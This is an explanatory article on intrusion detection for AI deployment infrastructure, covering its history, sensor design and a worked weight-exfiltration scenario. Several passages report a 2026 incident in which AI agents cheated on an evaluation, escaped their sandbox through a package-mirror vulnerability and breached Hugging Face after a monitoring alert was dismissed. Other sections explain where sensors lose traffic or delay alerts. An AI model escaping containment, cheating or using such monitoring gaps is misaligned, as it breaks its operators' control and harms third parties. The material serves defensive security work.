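# Intrusion detection systems for AI deployment infrastructure

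## What intrusion detection is and what surrounds an AI system

An intrusion detection system (IDS) collects records of activity from computers and networks, compares them with known attacks or normal behaviour, and alerts staff to possible break-ins or misuse of access. A company that runs AI models has the usual reasons to use an IDS, and it also has model weights to protect. These are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights sit within the AI deployment infrastructure, which consists of the servers, networks, storage, identity services and supporting software that the company uses to run, test and serve the model. The company may also need to detect rule-breaking by the model itself, since many models now write and execute code as part of their work.

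A detection system has four components. Sensors record activity on a network or computer as events. An event database stores these events, along with alerts, descriptions of known attacks and profiles of normal behaviour. An analysis module decides whether events warrant an alert. A management station configures the sensors, checks that they work, sends them rules and presents alerts to staff.

### Basic terms

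Two guides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out most of the vocabulary of intrusion detection. *Intrusion Detection Systems* (2001) defines an intrusion as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer or network, or to bypass its security mechanisms, so a series of failed password guesses counts. Its replacement, the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), uses the wider notion of an incident, which is a violation or imminent threat of violation of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. An incident need not be malicious, and one of the guide's examples is a person who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine. The wider definition suits AI systems well because a program can break an access policy without anyone intending harm.

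NIST has not replaced the 2007 text. It issued a draft revision in 2012, but in July 2022 it said it had retired the draft because the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies or threats. The 2007 text's basic terms are less dated than its examples, which include telnet logins and e-mailed picture files.

An event is one recorded action, such as a login, a file read or a connection between two machines. An alert is the system's report that one or more events may be part of an intrusion. Wood and Erlinger (2007) wrote the memo *Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Requirements* for engineers who wanted different vendors' products to exchange alerts. They distinguish the sensor, which collects data and forwards events, from the analyser, which examines the events and sends the alert, but note that many products combine the two in one piece of software.

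The analyser's simplest method is to search for signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. In NIST's example, an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe" identifies a particular piece of malicious software. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Real signatures are usually less crude than a file name, but they share this weakness. NIST's 2007 guide rates the method very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against new ones and many variants of old ones. Simple signature matching also misses attacks made up of several steps when no single step looks like an attack.

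Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags activity that departs from it. The system observes a network, a machine or a user for some days or weeks and builds a profile, which might record that web traffic takes up 13% of the bandwidth in working hours. It then raises an alert when the current figure is far from the profile. It can therefore detect attacks that nobody has seen before. But harmless activity can be unusual too. If a maintenance job moves large files once a month and the training period missed it, the next run will probably trigger an alert. Similarly, when engineers at an AI company copy a new model's weights to their servers, this can look like a theft if the profile comes from a quiet week.

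A third method, stateful protocol analysis, uses a vendor-supplied model of how a network protocol should behave and flags departures from it, such as a file-transfer client that issues commands before it has logged in. Most products use more than one method.

An alert on a real intrusion is a true positive, and an alert on harmless activity is a false positive. An intrusion that produces no alert is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, not the share of alerts that are false. No system eliminates both kinds of error, and according to NIST, reducing one usually increases the other. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks, so their analysts spend more time reviewing false alerts.

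### Network sensors and host sensors

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) has sensors that read network traffic. A host intrusion detection system (HIDS) has sensors that run on the computer they watch, where they can follow logins, running programs, file access and changes of configuration. (NIST calls the sensor on a host an "agent", an unlucky word now that AI systems which carry out tasks with software tools go by the same name.)

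An intruder who controls one machine in a cluster might try to connect once to each of 500 others to find out which respond. The host sensor on each of the 500 records a single failed connection, which is not unusual. A network sensor on the link between them records one machine contacting 500 others within a minute, an easily recognised pattern.

Now suppose the intruder opens an encrypted session to the storage server and reads the files that hold the model weights. The network sensor can record that two machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but it cannot read the content. The host sensor on the storage server works where the data is unencrypted, so it can record which account and program opened which files. It can also record whether an attack succeeded. NIST's 2001 guide points out that most network systems of the time could detect only that an attack had begun, and administrators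 then had to examine each target by hand.

A sensor on the host gives a better view than one on the network, but staff must install and maintain it on every machine, it takes computing power from the machine's other work, and an intruder who takes over the machine may switch it off. A network sensor is easier to hide and protect, though it may fail to process all the traffic on a busy link. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin summarising the NIST guide, repeats the guide's advice that most environments need both types.

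### Detecting and blocking

A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, so by the time it detects an attack, the original packets are on their way to the target or already there. All the traffic passes through an inline sensor, which can drop any attack it detects. An intrusion detection system (IDS) that can also stop attacks is called an intrusion prevention system (IPS). Administrators can usually turn off the blocking functions of an IPS, which makes it an IDS. A passive sensor can try to break a connection by injecting packets of its own, but NIST considers this generally less effective than inline blocking.

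The same division exists on hosts. A sensor that periodically compares files with stored checksums (short numerical fingerprints of their contents) can detect a change only after it has happened, while one that sits between programs and the file system can block the access.

Blocking makes false positives more disruptive. An inline sensor that errs stops legitimate work, which in an AI cluster could mean a service that many customers depend on, whereas a passive sensor's error only wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time on a harmless event. Some sensors therefore have a simulation mode that only records what they would have blocked, so administrators can correct the rules before they turn blocking on.

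### What surrounds a model

Layouts differ between companies, and a small firm may rent most of the parts from a cloud provider, but the same parts recur. A customer's request first reaches the request gateway, the server that faces the internet. The gateway checks the customer's credentials, enforces usage limits and passes the request to an inference server, which does the computing. When an inference server starts, it loads the model weights from weight storage into the memory of its accelerators, chips that perform neural network arithmetic at high speed. Every inference server therefore needs access to weight storage, which makes any account with that access worth stealing.

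Other machines run data-processing workers, which are programs that convert, check and index files, such as datasets for training or testing. These workers don't handle customers' questions, but they often have to open files made by strangers, which exposes them to attack. The intruder in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited weaknesses in the data-processing pipeline, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

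A cluster orchestrator, such as the widely used Kubernetes, decides which program runs on which machine, and starts, stops and restarts programs as needed. Whoever controls the orchestrator can run software across the whole cluster, so a compromised worker that can reach it is more dangerous than the worker's modest job suggests. The security vendor Elastic, in an analysis that also promotes its own detection rules, says the compromised Hugging Face worker was inside a Kubernetes cluster and the intruder used stolen credentials to move from there to other clusters. Security staff call this lateral movement. Credentials come from the identity service, which establishes who each person or program is and what each may do. Someone who steals a trusted program's credential gains that program's permissions.

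The last two parts, the sandbox and the package mirror, exist mainly because models write code. A sandbox is a closed environment where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. OpenAI says its sandbox limits both the code a model can run and the effects of the model's actions on the outside world, with internet access switched off for some tasks. Programs usually need other software, which a sandbox without internet access cannot download. A package mirror solves this by keeping copies of public software packages inside the company's network. OpenAI used Artifactory, an internally hosted product, as its mirror and gave its models access to it.

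### Three sources of a breach

NIST's 2001 guide attributes intrusions to people, either attackers who come in from the internet or authorised users who misuse their privileges or try to gain more. In an AI deployment, intrusions can also come from a non-human source.

The outsider has to get in somewhere, perhaps through the gateway, a malicious file or a stolen password, and a sensor at that point has a chance to record the entry. An insider crosses no boundary. A researcher who has permission to load model weights for an experiment, and who copies them to a private drive, uses a valid account on an approved machine. What gives the theft away, if anything does, is the quantity, the destination or the hour. (An outsider with a stolen password looks much the same, at least at first.)

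The third source is the AI workload itself, when a model acts outside the environment its operator permits. Like an employee, the model starts inside the operator's systems. Its assigned task may be to run commands, install packages or even hunt for security flaws, so a forbidden act can look much like its normal work. This can happen without a hostile person directing the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that examined the 2026 incident at OpenAI, reports that OpenAI meant to keep its agents fully isolated from one another, and that many of them used the package repository to look for a way to cheat. Most of these agents had mistakenly been given a task they could not complete.

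Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, likewise treat AI agents that act against their own infrastructure as a risk beyond traditional software compromise. They gathered the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked the study of such "self-attacks" fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The ranking reflects opinion and does not measure how often such attacks occur. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring.

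How a breach's source is classified can depend on whose network one is defending. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. The agents were OpenAI's, so Hugging Face faced an outside intruder while OpenAI faced a workload that had left its sandbox.

### Why prevention is not enough

Companies need intrusion detection because they cannot prevent every breach. NIST's 2001 guide gives reasons for this that still largely apply. Some old operating systems can no longer be patched. Where patches exist, administrators with many machines may lack the time to install them all, and users may depend on a service with known weaknesses. People make configuration mistakes, and the access rules they write almost never match the policy they intended, so legitimate users can do things they should not.

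A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone first exploits it, so no patch is ready. In its technical report on the 2026 incident, OpenAI attributes its agents' exit from the sandbox to a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory.

The same case shows a problem that better patching would not fix. The sandbox had no direct route to the internet, but OpenAI had deliberately allowed a route through the package service because the models needed it. Tech Wire Asia (2026) concludes that package registries, software mirrors and other approved dependencies are part of the containment boundary. Blocking some connections does not prevent misuse of the permitted ones, and the company cannot block them all without making the sandbox useless. It can, however, inspect the traffic on the connections it allows. Insiders pose the same difficulty because access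 controls have already let them in.

Detection also helps check that prevention is working. An IDS with a copy of the firewall's rules can raise an alert when it detects traffic that the firewall should have blocked, revealing a configuration error before an intruder finds it. It can also detect the probing that often precedes an attack. After a breach, its records help staff work out what the intruder reached and what they must repair.

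An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own report. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue.

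## From audit logs to network sensors, 1980–1999

Mainframe owners logged users' activity for billing long before anyone searched the logs for intruders. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report by James P. Anderson Co. for an unnamed customer, was an early plan for using the same logs to find misuse. The customer already produced weekly or monthly audit reports, but these were useful mainly for detecting attempts to open forbidden files. A programmer who bypassed the usual application and read a database directly often left no trace in the application's logs.

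### The intruder with a valid password

The report classifies intruders by what they are authorized to use. An external penetrator has no right to use the computer, and may be a stranger on a telephone line or an employee in the building. An internal penetrator is allowed to use the computer but not the data in question. Someone entitled to use both can still abuse that access, which the report calls misfeasance. According to the report, internal penetration is more common than external penetration at many sites because insiders already have access to the computer, which is the hardest barrier to get past.

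For detection, the report divides the people inside into three classes. A masquerader logs in with somebody else's name and password, so the computer treats them as that person. Because the account's real owner is also working, the masquerader adds to the account's usual activity. This may show up as logins at odd hours, more frequent use, more data read, or access to unfamiliar files. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to find because there may be no extra activity at all. According to the report, monitoring should catch a user who copies a great many records, but not one who takes only two too many.

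The clandestine user, whom the report calls "the little man who isn't there", has seized control of the operating system and can stop it from writing log entries. As partial remedies, the report suggests continually comparing the operating system's code with a reference copy and keeping independent logs at several points, so that an intruder would have to suppress all of them. File-integrity checkers and network sensors later put these ideas into practice.

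Finding a masquerader requires some idea of what is normal for the account. In one example, James P. Anderson Co. counted five users' logins in each hour of two days about 20 days apart, squared the difference for each hour, and added up the 24 results. The users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a security officer would look into the third and perhaps the fifth. The company's report acknowledges that the measure is crude. A user who logs in three times at nine o'clock on one day and three times at ten on the other scores 3² + 3² = 18, even though the logins shifted by only an hour.

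The firm's prototype ran once a day. It grouped sessions that used the same set of files and compared each session's length, input and output with fixed limits and with the group's history. It reported any session with a figure more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean.) The report says such a figure is in the "five percent range", which looks like a slip. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 1% of them lie that far out, and the 5% limit is 1.96 standard deviations.

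Most systems did not record failed logins because there were too many users and the records took too much computing power. Recording them was also risky, since a legitimate user who mistyped one letter would leave a nearly correct password in the log. People also had to read the logs, and by 1988 there was so much audit data that Lunt (1988) argued for automated tools to search it in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*.

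### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gave the field its first general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that someone who breaks into a computer or abuses it will use it abnormally, and that the audit records will show this. The model has six parts: subjects, objects, audit records, profiles, anomaly records and activity rules.

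A subject is whatever starts an action, usually a user or a program running on a user's behalf. An object is what the subject acts on, such as a file, a program or a printer. Each audit record has six fields: the subject, the action, the object, any error that resulted, the resources used, and the time. In Denning's example, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a library directory where he has no permission to write. His command produces three records, one for running the copying program, one for reading the game file, and one for the failed write to the library. Because each record covers a single object, the system can keep statistics on that object.

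A profile describes how one or more subjects normally act on one or more objects. It tracks one quantity, which may be the number of events in some period, the time between two events, or the amount of a resource used. Denning lists five ways to decide whether a new value is abnormal. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as ten failed passwords in a few minutes. Another compares the value with the mean and standard deviation of earlier ones. A multivariate test checks two or more quantities together, such as processor time and output, because the combination may be abnormal even when each is normal. A Markov model estimates how often one type of event follows another and flags unlikely transitions. A time-series model also accounts for when events occur and how far apart they are.

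When a value fails its test, the system writes an anomaly record containing the event, the time and the profile concerned. Activity rules, each with a condition and an action, determine what the system does. When an audit record arrives, a rule updates the matching profiles and checks them. At the end of a day or week, a rule closes that period's counts and tests the totals. A new anomaly record may trigger an immediate warning to the security officer, and another rule periodically searches recent anomalies for patterns and reports on them. New users and new files have no history, so the system creates their profiles from templates.

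Denning's model was attractive because it didn't depend on a particular computer or on knowing that computer's weak points. Denning left open whether it could separate intrusions from all the other causes of unusual behaviour.

### A worked test, and what Chebyshev guarantees

Suppose a user opens the following numbers of files on eight working days: 40, 44, 36, 42, 38, 40, 46 and 34. The profile needs to keep only the count (8), the sum (320) and the sum of the squares (12,912), not the list itself. The mean is 320 / 8 = 40. The sample variance is (12,912 − 320²/8) / 7 = 16, and the standard deviation is its square root, 4.

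The security officer chooses a number d, and the system flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 40 files, a standard deviation of 4 and d = 4, the limits are 24 and 56. On the ninth day, the system writes an anomaly record if the user opens 57 files, but not if the user opens 50. James P. Anderson Co. used 2.58 standard deviations, which would lower the upper limit to about 50.3, so 52 files would count as abnormal.

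Denning justified her limits with Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem about any quantity with a finite variance. The probability that a value lies at least d standard deviations from the mean is never more than 1/d². The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, which is convenient, because computer use is often lopsided, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones. The price is a loose bound:

| d | Chebyshev's limit, any distribution | Actual share, normal distribution |
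| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 4.6% |
| 2.58 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.006% |

If a company tests one quantity for each of 1,000 honest users every day, with d = 4, Chebyshev's inequality limits the average to 62.5 false anomalies a day. If the quantity is normally distributed, the average is about one every 16 days. The inequality cannot be used to predict where between those figures a real system will fall. Testing ten quantities per user raises the limit to 625 a day.

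The guarantee from Chebyshev's inequality applies to the true mean and standard deviation, which eight days of data can only estimate. It also assumes that the user's habits stay the same, so a promotion or a new project can invalidate it. It covers only false alarms, and an intruder could open 56 files or fewer without triggering an alarm.

If the profile keeps learning, the ninth day's 50 files enter the history and raise the mean to about 41.1 and the standard deviation to 5.0. The upper limit then moves from 56 to about 61, so 57 files would raise an anomaly on the ninth day but pass on the tenth. The officer wants this adjustment when a user's job changes, but it can also make slow misuse look normal.

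### Watching the network

Denning's system needed audit records from every computer, and every type of computer wrote them differently. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, avoided this problem by reading the traffic between machines. Their conference paper, *Network Attacks and an Ethernet-Based Network Security Monitor* (Heberlein, Dias and colleagues, 1990), described the Network Security Monitor, an early NIDS. The paper explained that one monitor could see all the local traffic because Ethernet at the time broadcast every packet to all the devices on the cable.

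The monitor kept a table with four dimensions: the sending machine, the receiving machine, the service (such as mail or remote login) and the individual connection. For each connection, the table held the number of packets and the amount of data over a given period. The monitor could compare these figures with a profile of normal traffic or apply fixed rules to them. The table was too big to check cell by cell, so the monitor first checked groups, such as all traffic between two machines, and broke a group down only when it seemed wrong.

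The team tested three rules for 20 days on their own network. The monitor reported any pair of machines with more than 15 connections by one service, any machine that contacted more than 15 others by a login service, and any attempt to reach a machine that did not exist. It issued 80 warnings, an average of four a day. Most came from workstations running many windows on a remote computer, or from the central mail server. Others were caused by people backing up their files or playing a multiplayer game called *Empire*. One warning, about more than 300 requests for information on users, was caused by a colleague simulating an attack as part of the test. As a sensible precaution, the person who wrote the rules had not discussed the attacks with the attacker, but the team also says its simulated attacks all caused noticeable jumps in activity.

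Heberlein and colleagues had not yet tested the profiles. They calculated that the machines regularly used only 0.6% of the possible combinations of two hosts and a service, and concluded that a random attack had a 0.6% chance of using a familiar combination. That figure overstates the method's effectiveness, because attackers do not choose at random, and popular services on busy servers are among the most likely targets. They also warned that an intruder who guesses a password and copies one file may leave no obvious trace in the traffic, and they wanted host monitors as well.

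The Distributed Intrusion Detection System (DIDS), which the Davis group built with Haystack Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory from 1990 to 1992, combined host and network monitoring. Sensors on the hosts read audit records, a network monitor read the traffic, and all of them reported to a central expert system called the Director. The Director's main task was to track people. It assigned each person a number at first login and tried to keep that number attached to them as they changed accounts or moved to other machines.

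*DIDS* (Heberlein, 2012) includes pictures from a demonstration on 20 September 1991. In one, a user logs in from outside to a machine called ararat, then moves to fuji and then to erebus, and the Director shows this as one path belonging to one person. In another, a user has opened unusually many files on several machines. No single machine has enough evidence to report a problem, but the Director combines the small warnings, raises the user's suspicion score to 40 and turns the bar on the screen red. The analyst could then open a live copy of the session and see what the user typed.

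This was an early form of the lateral movement tracking that security staff now need. It depended on suitable audit logs. A law required all US government computers to produce them by 1992, and the designers assumed they would, but that did not happen. According to Heberlein, the Air Force eventually installed only the network monitor and a central Director across its network. He was a designer recalling the system 21 years later, and he gives no figures for how many real intrusions it caught.

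### From packets to an alert

In the late 1990s, Martin Roesch released Snort, a free network sensor, under an open-source licence. Commercial systems then cost at least thousands of dollars and sometimes hundreds of thousands (Roesch, *Snort*, 1999). Snort was about 100 kilobytes compressed, looked for signatures, and suited small, lightly used networks.

Here is a slightly shortened rule from his paper:

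`alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 80 (content: "/cgi-bin/phf";)`

This rule makes Snort raise an alert when a TCP packet from any address and port goes to port 80, the usual port for web traffic, on any machine in the 10.1.1 network and contains the text "/cgi-bin/phf". Phf was a directory program shipped with early web servers, and attackers looked for it because it had a well-known security hole.

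To apply a rule like this, a full signature engine first captures the packet. The sensor's network card accepts traffic addressed to other machines, and a software library (libpcap, in Snort's case) passes a copy to the engine. A filter may discard traffic that no rule covers. The engine then decodes the packet's headers, layer by layer, to find the sender, recipient, ports and control flags.

Next, the engine has to reassemble the traffic. A router may split a large packet into fragments, and TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, divides a long message into numbered segments that can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. If one packet ends with "/cgi-bin/" and the next starts with "phf", neither contains the full text in the rule. The engine therefore stores the pieces and puts them in order, as the web server does before it reads the request, and then searches the resulting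 stream. This uses memory for every open connection.

The engine then decodes the protocol. It splits the web request into parts, such as the requested address and the body, and rewrites alternative spellings of the address in one standard form. It can then look for "/cgi-bin/phf" only in the requested address. A plain search of the whole packet would also match a message warning a colleague about phf.

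The last step is rule matching, which Snort speeds up by running the quickest tests first. It groups rules that share addresses and ports. If 45 rules about web probes have the same header, Snort checks that header once and skips all 45 if the packet doesn't match it. It searches for text last because that takes the most computing power. A rule matches only if all its conditions hold. The 1999 version acted on the first matching rule and checked no others, so a packet that matched two alert rules produced only one alert. Snort then logged the packet for later study.

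That version had no TCP reassembly, and Roesch acknowledged that the commercial Network Flight Recorder was ahead of it here. As a stopgap for handling fragments, a rule could raise an alert on any smaller than, for example, 128 bytes, since almost no commercial equipment produced fragments smaller than 256 bytes. Roesch promised full reassembly in later releases.

Snort shortened the time between the discovery of an attack and the first rule against it. A user could run the attack on a test network, record the packets, pick out bytes that ordinary traffic was unlikely to contain, and put them in a rule. When researchers published an attack on Microsoft's web server, Snort users had rules for it within hours. Writing a rule took some judgement, because a rule that searches too narrow a part of the packet may miss the same attack in a slightly different position, and one that searches for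 something too common produces more alerts than staff can handle.

### Events and policy in Bro

Vern Paxson began work on another network sensor, Bro, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 1995, and the laboratory started using it in 1996, according to the website of the project, which was renamed Zeek in 2018. Paxson's paper *Bro* describes a design that separates working out what happened on the network from deciding whether it is cause for concern, two jobs that a Snort rule combines.

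The paper's section *Event engine* explains that the engine checks that a packet's headers are well formed, then looks up the connection by its two addresses and two port numbers, or starts a new entry if there is none. It passes the packet to a handler for that connection, which may produce events. Paxson's presentation *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time* lists several kinds of events. Some concern connections, such as an attempt to open one. Others concern applications, such as a file-transfer request or a line typed at login, and others describe an activity, such as a successful login or the use of one machine as a stepping stone to another.

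An event describes network activity without indicating whether it is suspicious. The engine puts events in a queue, and an interpreter runs the site's policy scripts on them in the order they arrived. If an administrator logs in from abroad at night, the engine produces the same login event at a university and at a bank, but the university's script might just record it while the bank's might notify someone at once. Either site can change its response by editing its script, without touching the code that interprets network protocols. A script can also store information about earlier events, so it can count how many machines one address has contacted and respond when the count reaches fifteen.

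To save time, Bro's engine doesn't try to detect an event if no script has a handler for it, so Bro may not even record activity that the scripts don't cover. Scripts can also contain errors, and an error in a security policy can go unnoticed for a long time, so Paxson chose a strongly typed language. For example, it treats network addresses and port numbers as different types and rejects a script that confuses them.

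Snort is easier to learn than Bro, and a one-line rule is often enough to detect a known attack. Bro takes more work to use, but it can express conditions that involve several packets, connections or machines.

### Comparing files with their hashes

An intruder who controls a machine often changes its files, perhaps to keep a way back in or to hide the break-in. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire in 1992 to detect such changes and described it in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (1994). Tripwire puts into practice James P. Anderson Co.'s earlier suggestion of comparing files with a reference copy, but it stores short fingerprints instead of whole files.

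The fingerprints come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. MD5, one of the functions that Tripwire used, produces 128 bits, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. For the text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the result begins 9e107d9d. With a full stop added at the end, it begins e4d909c2. Even a tiny change is obvious, though the result doesn't show where the change is or how large. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the bytes, would be easy to defeat, because an intruder could adjust a few other bytes to restore the old total.

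An administrator using Tripwire first lists the files and directories to watch and the properties that should stay constant. A system program should not change at all, but a log file keeps growing, so Tripwire can check its owner and permissions and ignore its size and contents. While the machine is still clean, Tripwire computes hashes of the files and stores them in a database. At each later run it computes them again and reports any file that someone has added, deleted or altered. The administrator then decides whether the change was legitimate and, if so, updates the database.

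The method needs neither a list of attacks nor statistics, because a changed hash shows that the file has changed. The administrator still has to find out why, and a routine software update can alter hundreds of files at once. An intruder could edit the hash database along with the files, so Kim and Spafford recommended keeping it on a medium that the machine cannot write to. An intruder with full control of the operating system might also feed the checker false information. In 2004, researchers showed how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Matching the hash of an existing file is harder, but newer systems use stronger functions such as SHA-256.

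A hash check also takes time. At one gigabyte per second, reading a terabyte of model weights takes about 17 minutes. A more basic limit is that the check can detect tampering with the weights but not copying, because copying a file doesn't change its contents or its hash.

### Profiles of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest, Steven Hofmeyr, Anil Somayaji and Thomas Longstaff profiled the behavior of running programs, whereas Denning had mostly profiled users. A mail server does a limited range of things, and its behavior varies less from day to day than most people's does.

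One method recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read data or start another program. It kept only the order of the calls and ignored details such as which file was opened. During normal operation, it slid a short window along the sequence and noted which calls followed each other and how far apart they were.

Take a program that copies data in two blocks: open, read, write, read, write, close. With a window of three calls, the profile is:

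| Call | Next call | Next call but one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open | read | write |
| read | write | read or close |
| write | read or close | write |

Later the same program makes the calls open, read, read, write, write, close. Each call appears as many times as before, so a simple count would find no difference. A window of three gives nine pairs to check, five of adjacent calls and four of calls two places apart. Two of the adjacent pairs, "read, read" and "write, write", are not in the profile. None of the four pairs two places apart is in the profile either. These are open and read, read and write (twice), and write and close. Six of the nine pairs are mismatches, or 67%.

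A mismatch rate like that would trigger an alert, though an attack is not necessarily the cause. The program may just have read both blocks before writing them. The training period has to be long enough to include such harmless variations, but a longer period is more likely to include an intrusion too.

Forrest and colleagues used somewhat longer windows on real programs, mainly the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr. They found that the profiles stabilized during normal use, and that several known attacks on these programs produced call sequences not found in the profiles. Such an attack makes a trusted program do something unusual, like starting a command shell, which changes the order of its calls. These early experiments covered only a few programs and attacks, and could not establish how often the method would give a false alarm on a busy machine over months.

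Because the profile leaves out the details of each call, it can't distinguish a program that opens a harmless log from one that opens a password file if the calls come in the same order. It is also little help against a masquerader, because someone with a stolen password can run the ordinary copying program, which will make its ordinary calls. Only a profile of the account's owner, like Denning's, might show that the owner doesn't usually copy those files.

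## The four parts of a detection system, 1997–2007

In the late 1990s a company could run Snort on its network and Tripwire on its servers, but the two recorded results in different formats and nothing connected them. DIDS had been able to combine host and network monitoring because one project designed all its parts. In 1997 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the Common Intrusion Detection Framework (CIDF) so that the detection projects it was funding could exchange data and reuse each other's components.

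### Three versions of one design

CIDF divided a detection system into four kinds of component. Event generators collect events from a network, a computer or an application. Event analysers examine the events and produce findings, and event databases store both. Response units act on the findings, for example by closing a connection. A single program can fill several of these roles.

The components were to exchange messages in a common language, whose nested sentences could state, for example, that a certain user deleted a certain file at a certain time. The language could express almost anything, but two programs could describe the same event differently, and the receiving program had to handle both descriptions.

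The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group with the narrower aim of standardising only the link between analyser and manager, so that one manager could receive alerts from several vendors' products. In the model that Wood and Erlinger describe, the analyser sends its alerts to the manager, which notifies a human operator. An administrator, who may be the same person as the operator, sets the security policy.

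*The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF)* (Debar, Curry and Feinstein, 2007) specifies what an alert on that link should contain. An alert must give the analyser's identity, the time the analyser created the alert, and a name for what it detected. It can also give the source and target of the activity, the likely impact, the analyser's confidence and any action the analyser has already taken. The format doesn't specify how to classify an event, so one compliant analyser may report a scan of 500 machines as a single attack while another reports it as 500 attacks from one source.

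The format was published too late for the industry to adopt it as a common standard. Wood and Erlinger completed the last draft of their requirements in October 2002, but the IETF did not publish them until March 2007, after the working group had ended. IDMEF opens with a note that it is not a candidate for any level of internet standard. In 2007, NIST observed that no log format was widely accepted and that each product used its own.

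NIST's 2007 guide lists sensors (called agents on hosts), management servers, database servers and consoles. It lists no separate analyser, because in products of the time sensors did most of the analysis and some management servers did the rest.

| Job | CIDF | IETF | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observing | Event generator | Sensor | Sensor or agent |
| Deciding | Event analyser | Analyser | Sensor or agent, sometimes the management server |
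| Storing | Event database | No separate component | Database server |
| Managing | No separate component | Manager | Management server and console |
| Responding | Response unit | Any component, or a person | A function of sensors and other products |

By 2007, the field largely agreed on which jobs a detection system has to do, but not on a language for its components. The NIST guide is still the current edition. NIST says it will announce when it begins work on new guidance.

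### A weight file and an unknown address

Suppose inference server 17 serves model A. The program that answers customers' requests reads A's weights each time it starts. At 02:14:07 one night, it opens a 60-gigabyte file that holds the weights of model B, which this server doesn't normally use. At 02:14:52 it connects to an internet address that no machine in the cluster has contacted before and begins to upload the file at 500 megabits a second. The upload takes 16 minutes and finishes at 02:30:52.

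An intruder may have taken control of the program, or an engineer may be copying model B to a new hosting provider and may have forgotten to tell the security staff.

### Sensors

A host sensor on server 17 can record the file read, and a network sensor can record the connection if it sits where outgoing traffic (egress) leaves the cluster. NIST recommends placing network sensors at the divisions between networks, such as the border with the internet or the boundary between two internal networks that should stay apart. A sensor at the internet border alone would record the upload but not the earlier transfer from weight storage to server 17, because that transfer stays inside the cluster. An inline sensor often goes on the inner side of a firewall, where it has less traffic to process because the firewall has already discarded some.

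A passive sensor can get its copy of the traffic from a mirrored port, which NIST calls a spanning port. A network switch copies the traffic passing through it to this port. The method is cheap because most companies already own suitable switches. But someone may configure the port wrongly, and many switches have only one, which several monitoring tools may need. A switch under heavy load may also stop copying some of the traffic. The copied traffic can also exceed the port's capacity. A 10-gigabit link can carry 10 gigabits a second in each direction, so a switch that mirrors both directions to one 10-gigabit port may need to send 20 gigabits a second through a port that can send only 10.

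A network tap connects to the cable itself and copies all the traffic on it. The company has to buy the taps, and installing them usually interrupts the network. The interruption is probably worth it for a link that carries traffic out of an AI cluster, because a mirrored port is most likely to miss packets when the link is busy, and copying model weights in bulk can make it busy.

A sensor may receive more traffic than it can process. Vendors rate sensors by bandwidth, but according to NIST, capacity also depends on which protocols are in use, how deeply the sensor analyses them and how many connections it has to track at once. Even a small loss can matter a great deal if the sensor has to reassemble long messages. If it drops 1% of packets at random, the probability of receiving every packet is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for a 10-packet message, but about 37% for a 100-packet message. Real losses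 tend to come in bursts, which leave some messages intact and badly damage others. In the example, even a sensor with heavy losses would probably detect a 60-gigabyte upload, because it needs only the addresses and a rough byte count.

Companies with more traffic than one sensor can process may use a device called a load balancer to divide it among several. NIST warns that this can reduce accuracy. If two steps of an attack look harmless separately and go to different sensors, neither sensor has enough evidence to raise an alert.

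Overload causes a passive sensor to lose evidence, but it can cause an inline sensor to slow or interrupt the service. NIST therefore advises buying inline sensors that detect heavy load and either drop low-priority traffic or let some traffic through with little or no analysis. The company has to choose between these in advance. Letting traffic through keeps customers connected, but the sensor may then do the least analysis when the network is busiest.

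The most useful host sensor for this example places a layer of code, called a shim, between programs and the file system. The shim intercepts each attempt to open a file, so the sensor can check which program and account are requesting access, and whether to read or write. Some host sensors examine only logs and changes to files. They interfere less with the machine, but they would miss this read unless the operating system logged it.

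The speed of reporting also matters. NIST found that many host products sent alerts to the management server in batches every 15 to 60 minutes to reduce network load. With hourly batches, an alert about the read at 02:14 could arrive as late as 03:14, about 43 minutes after the upload had finished.

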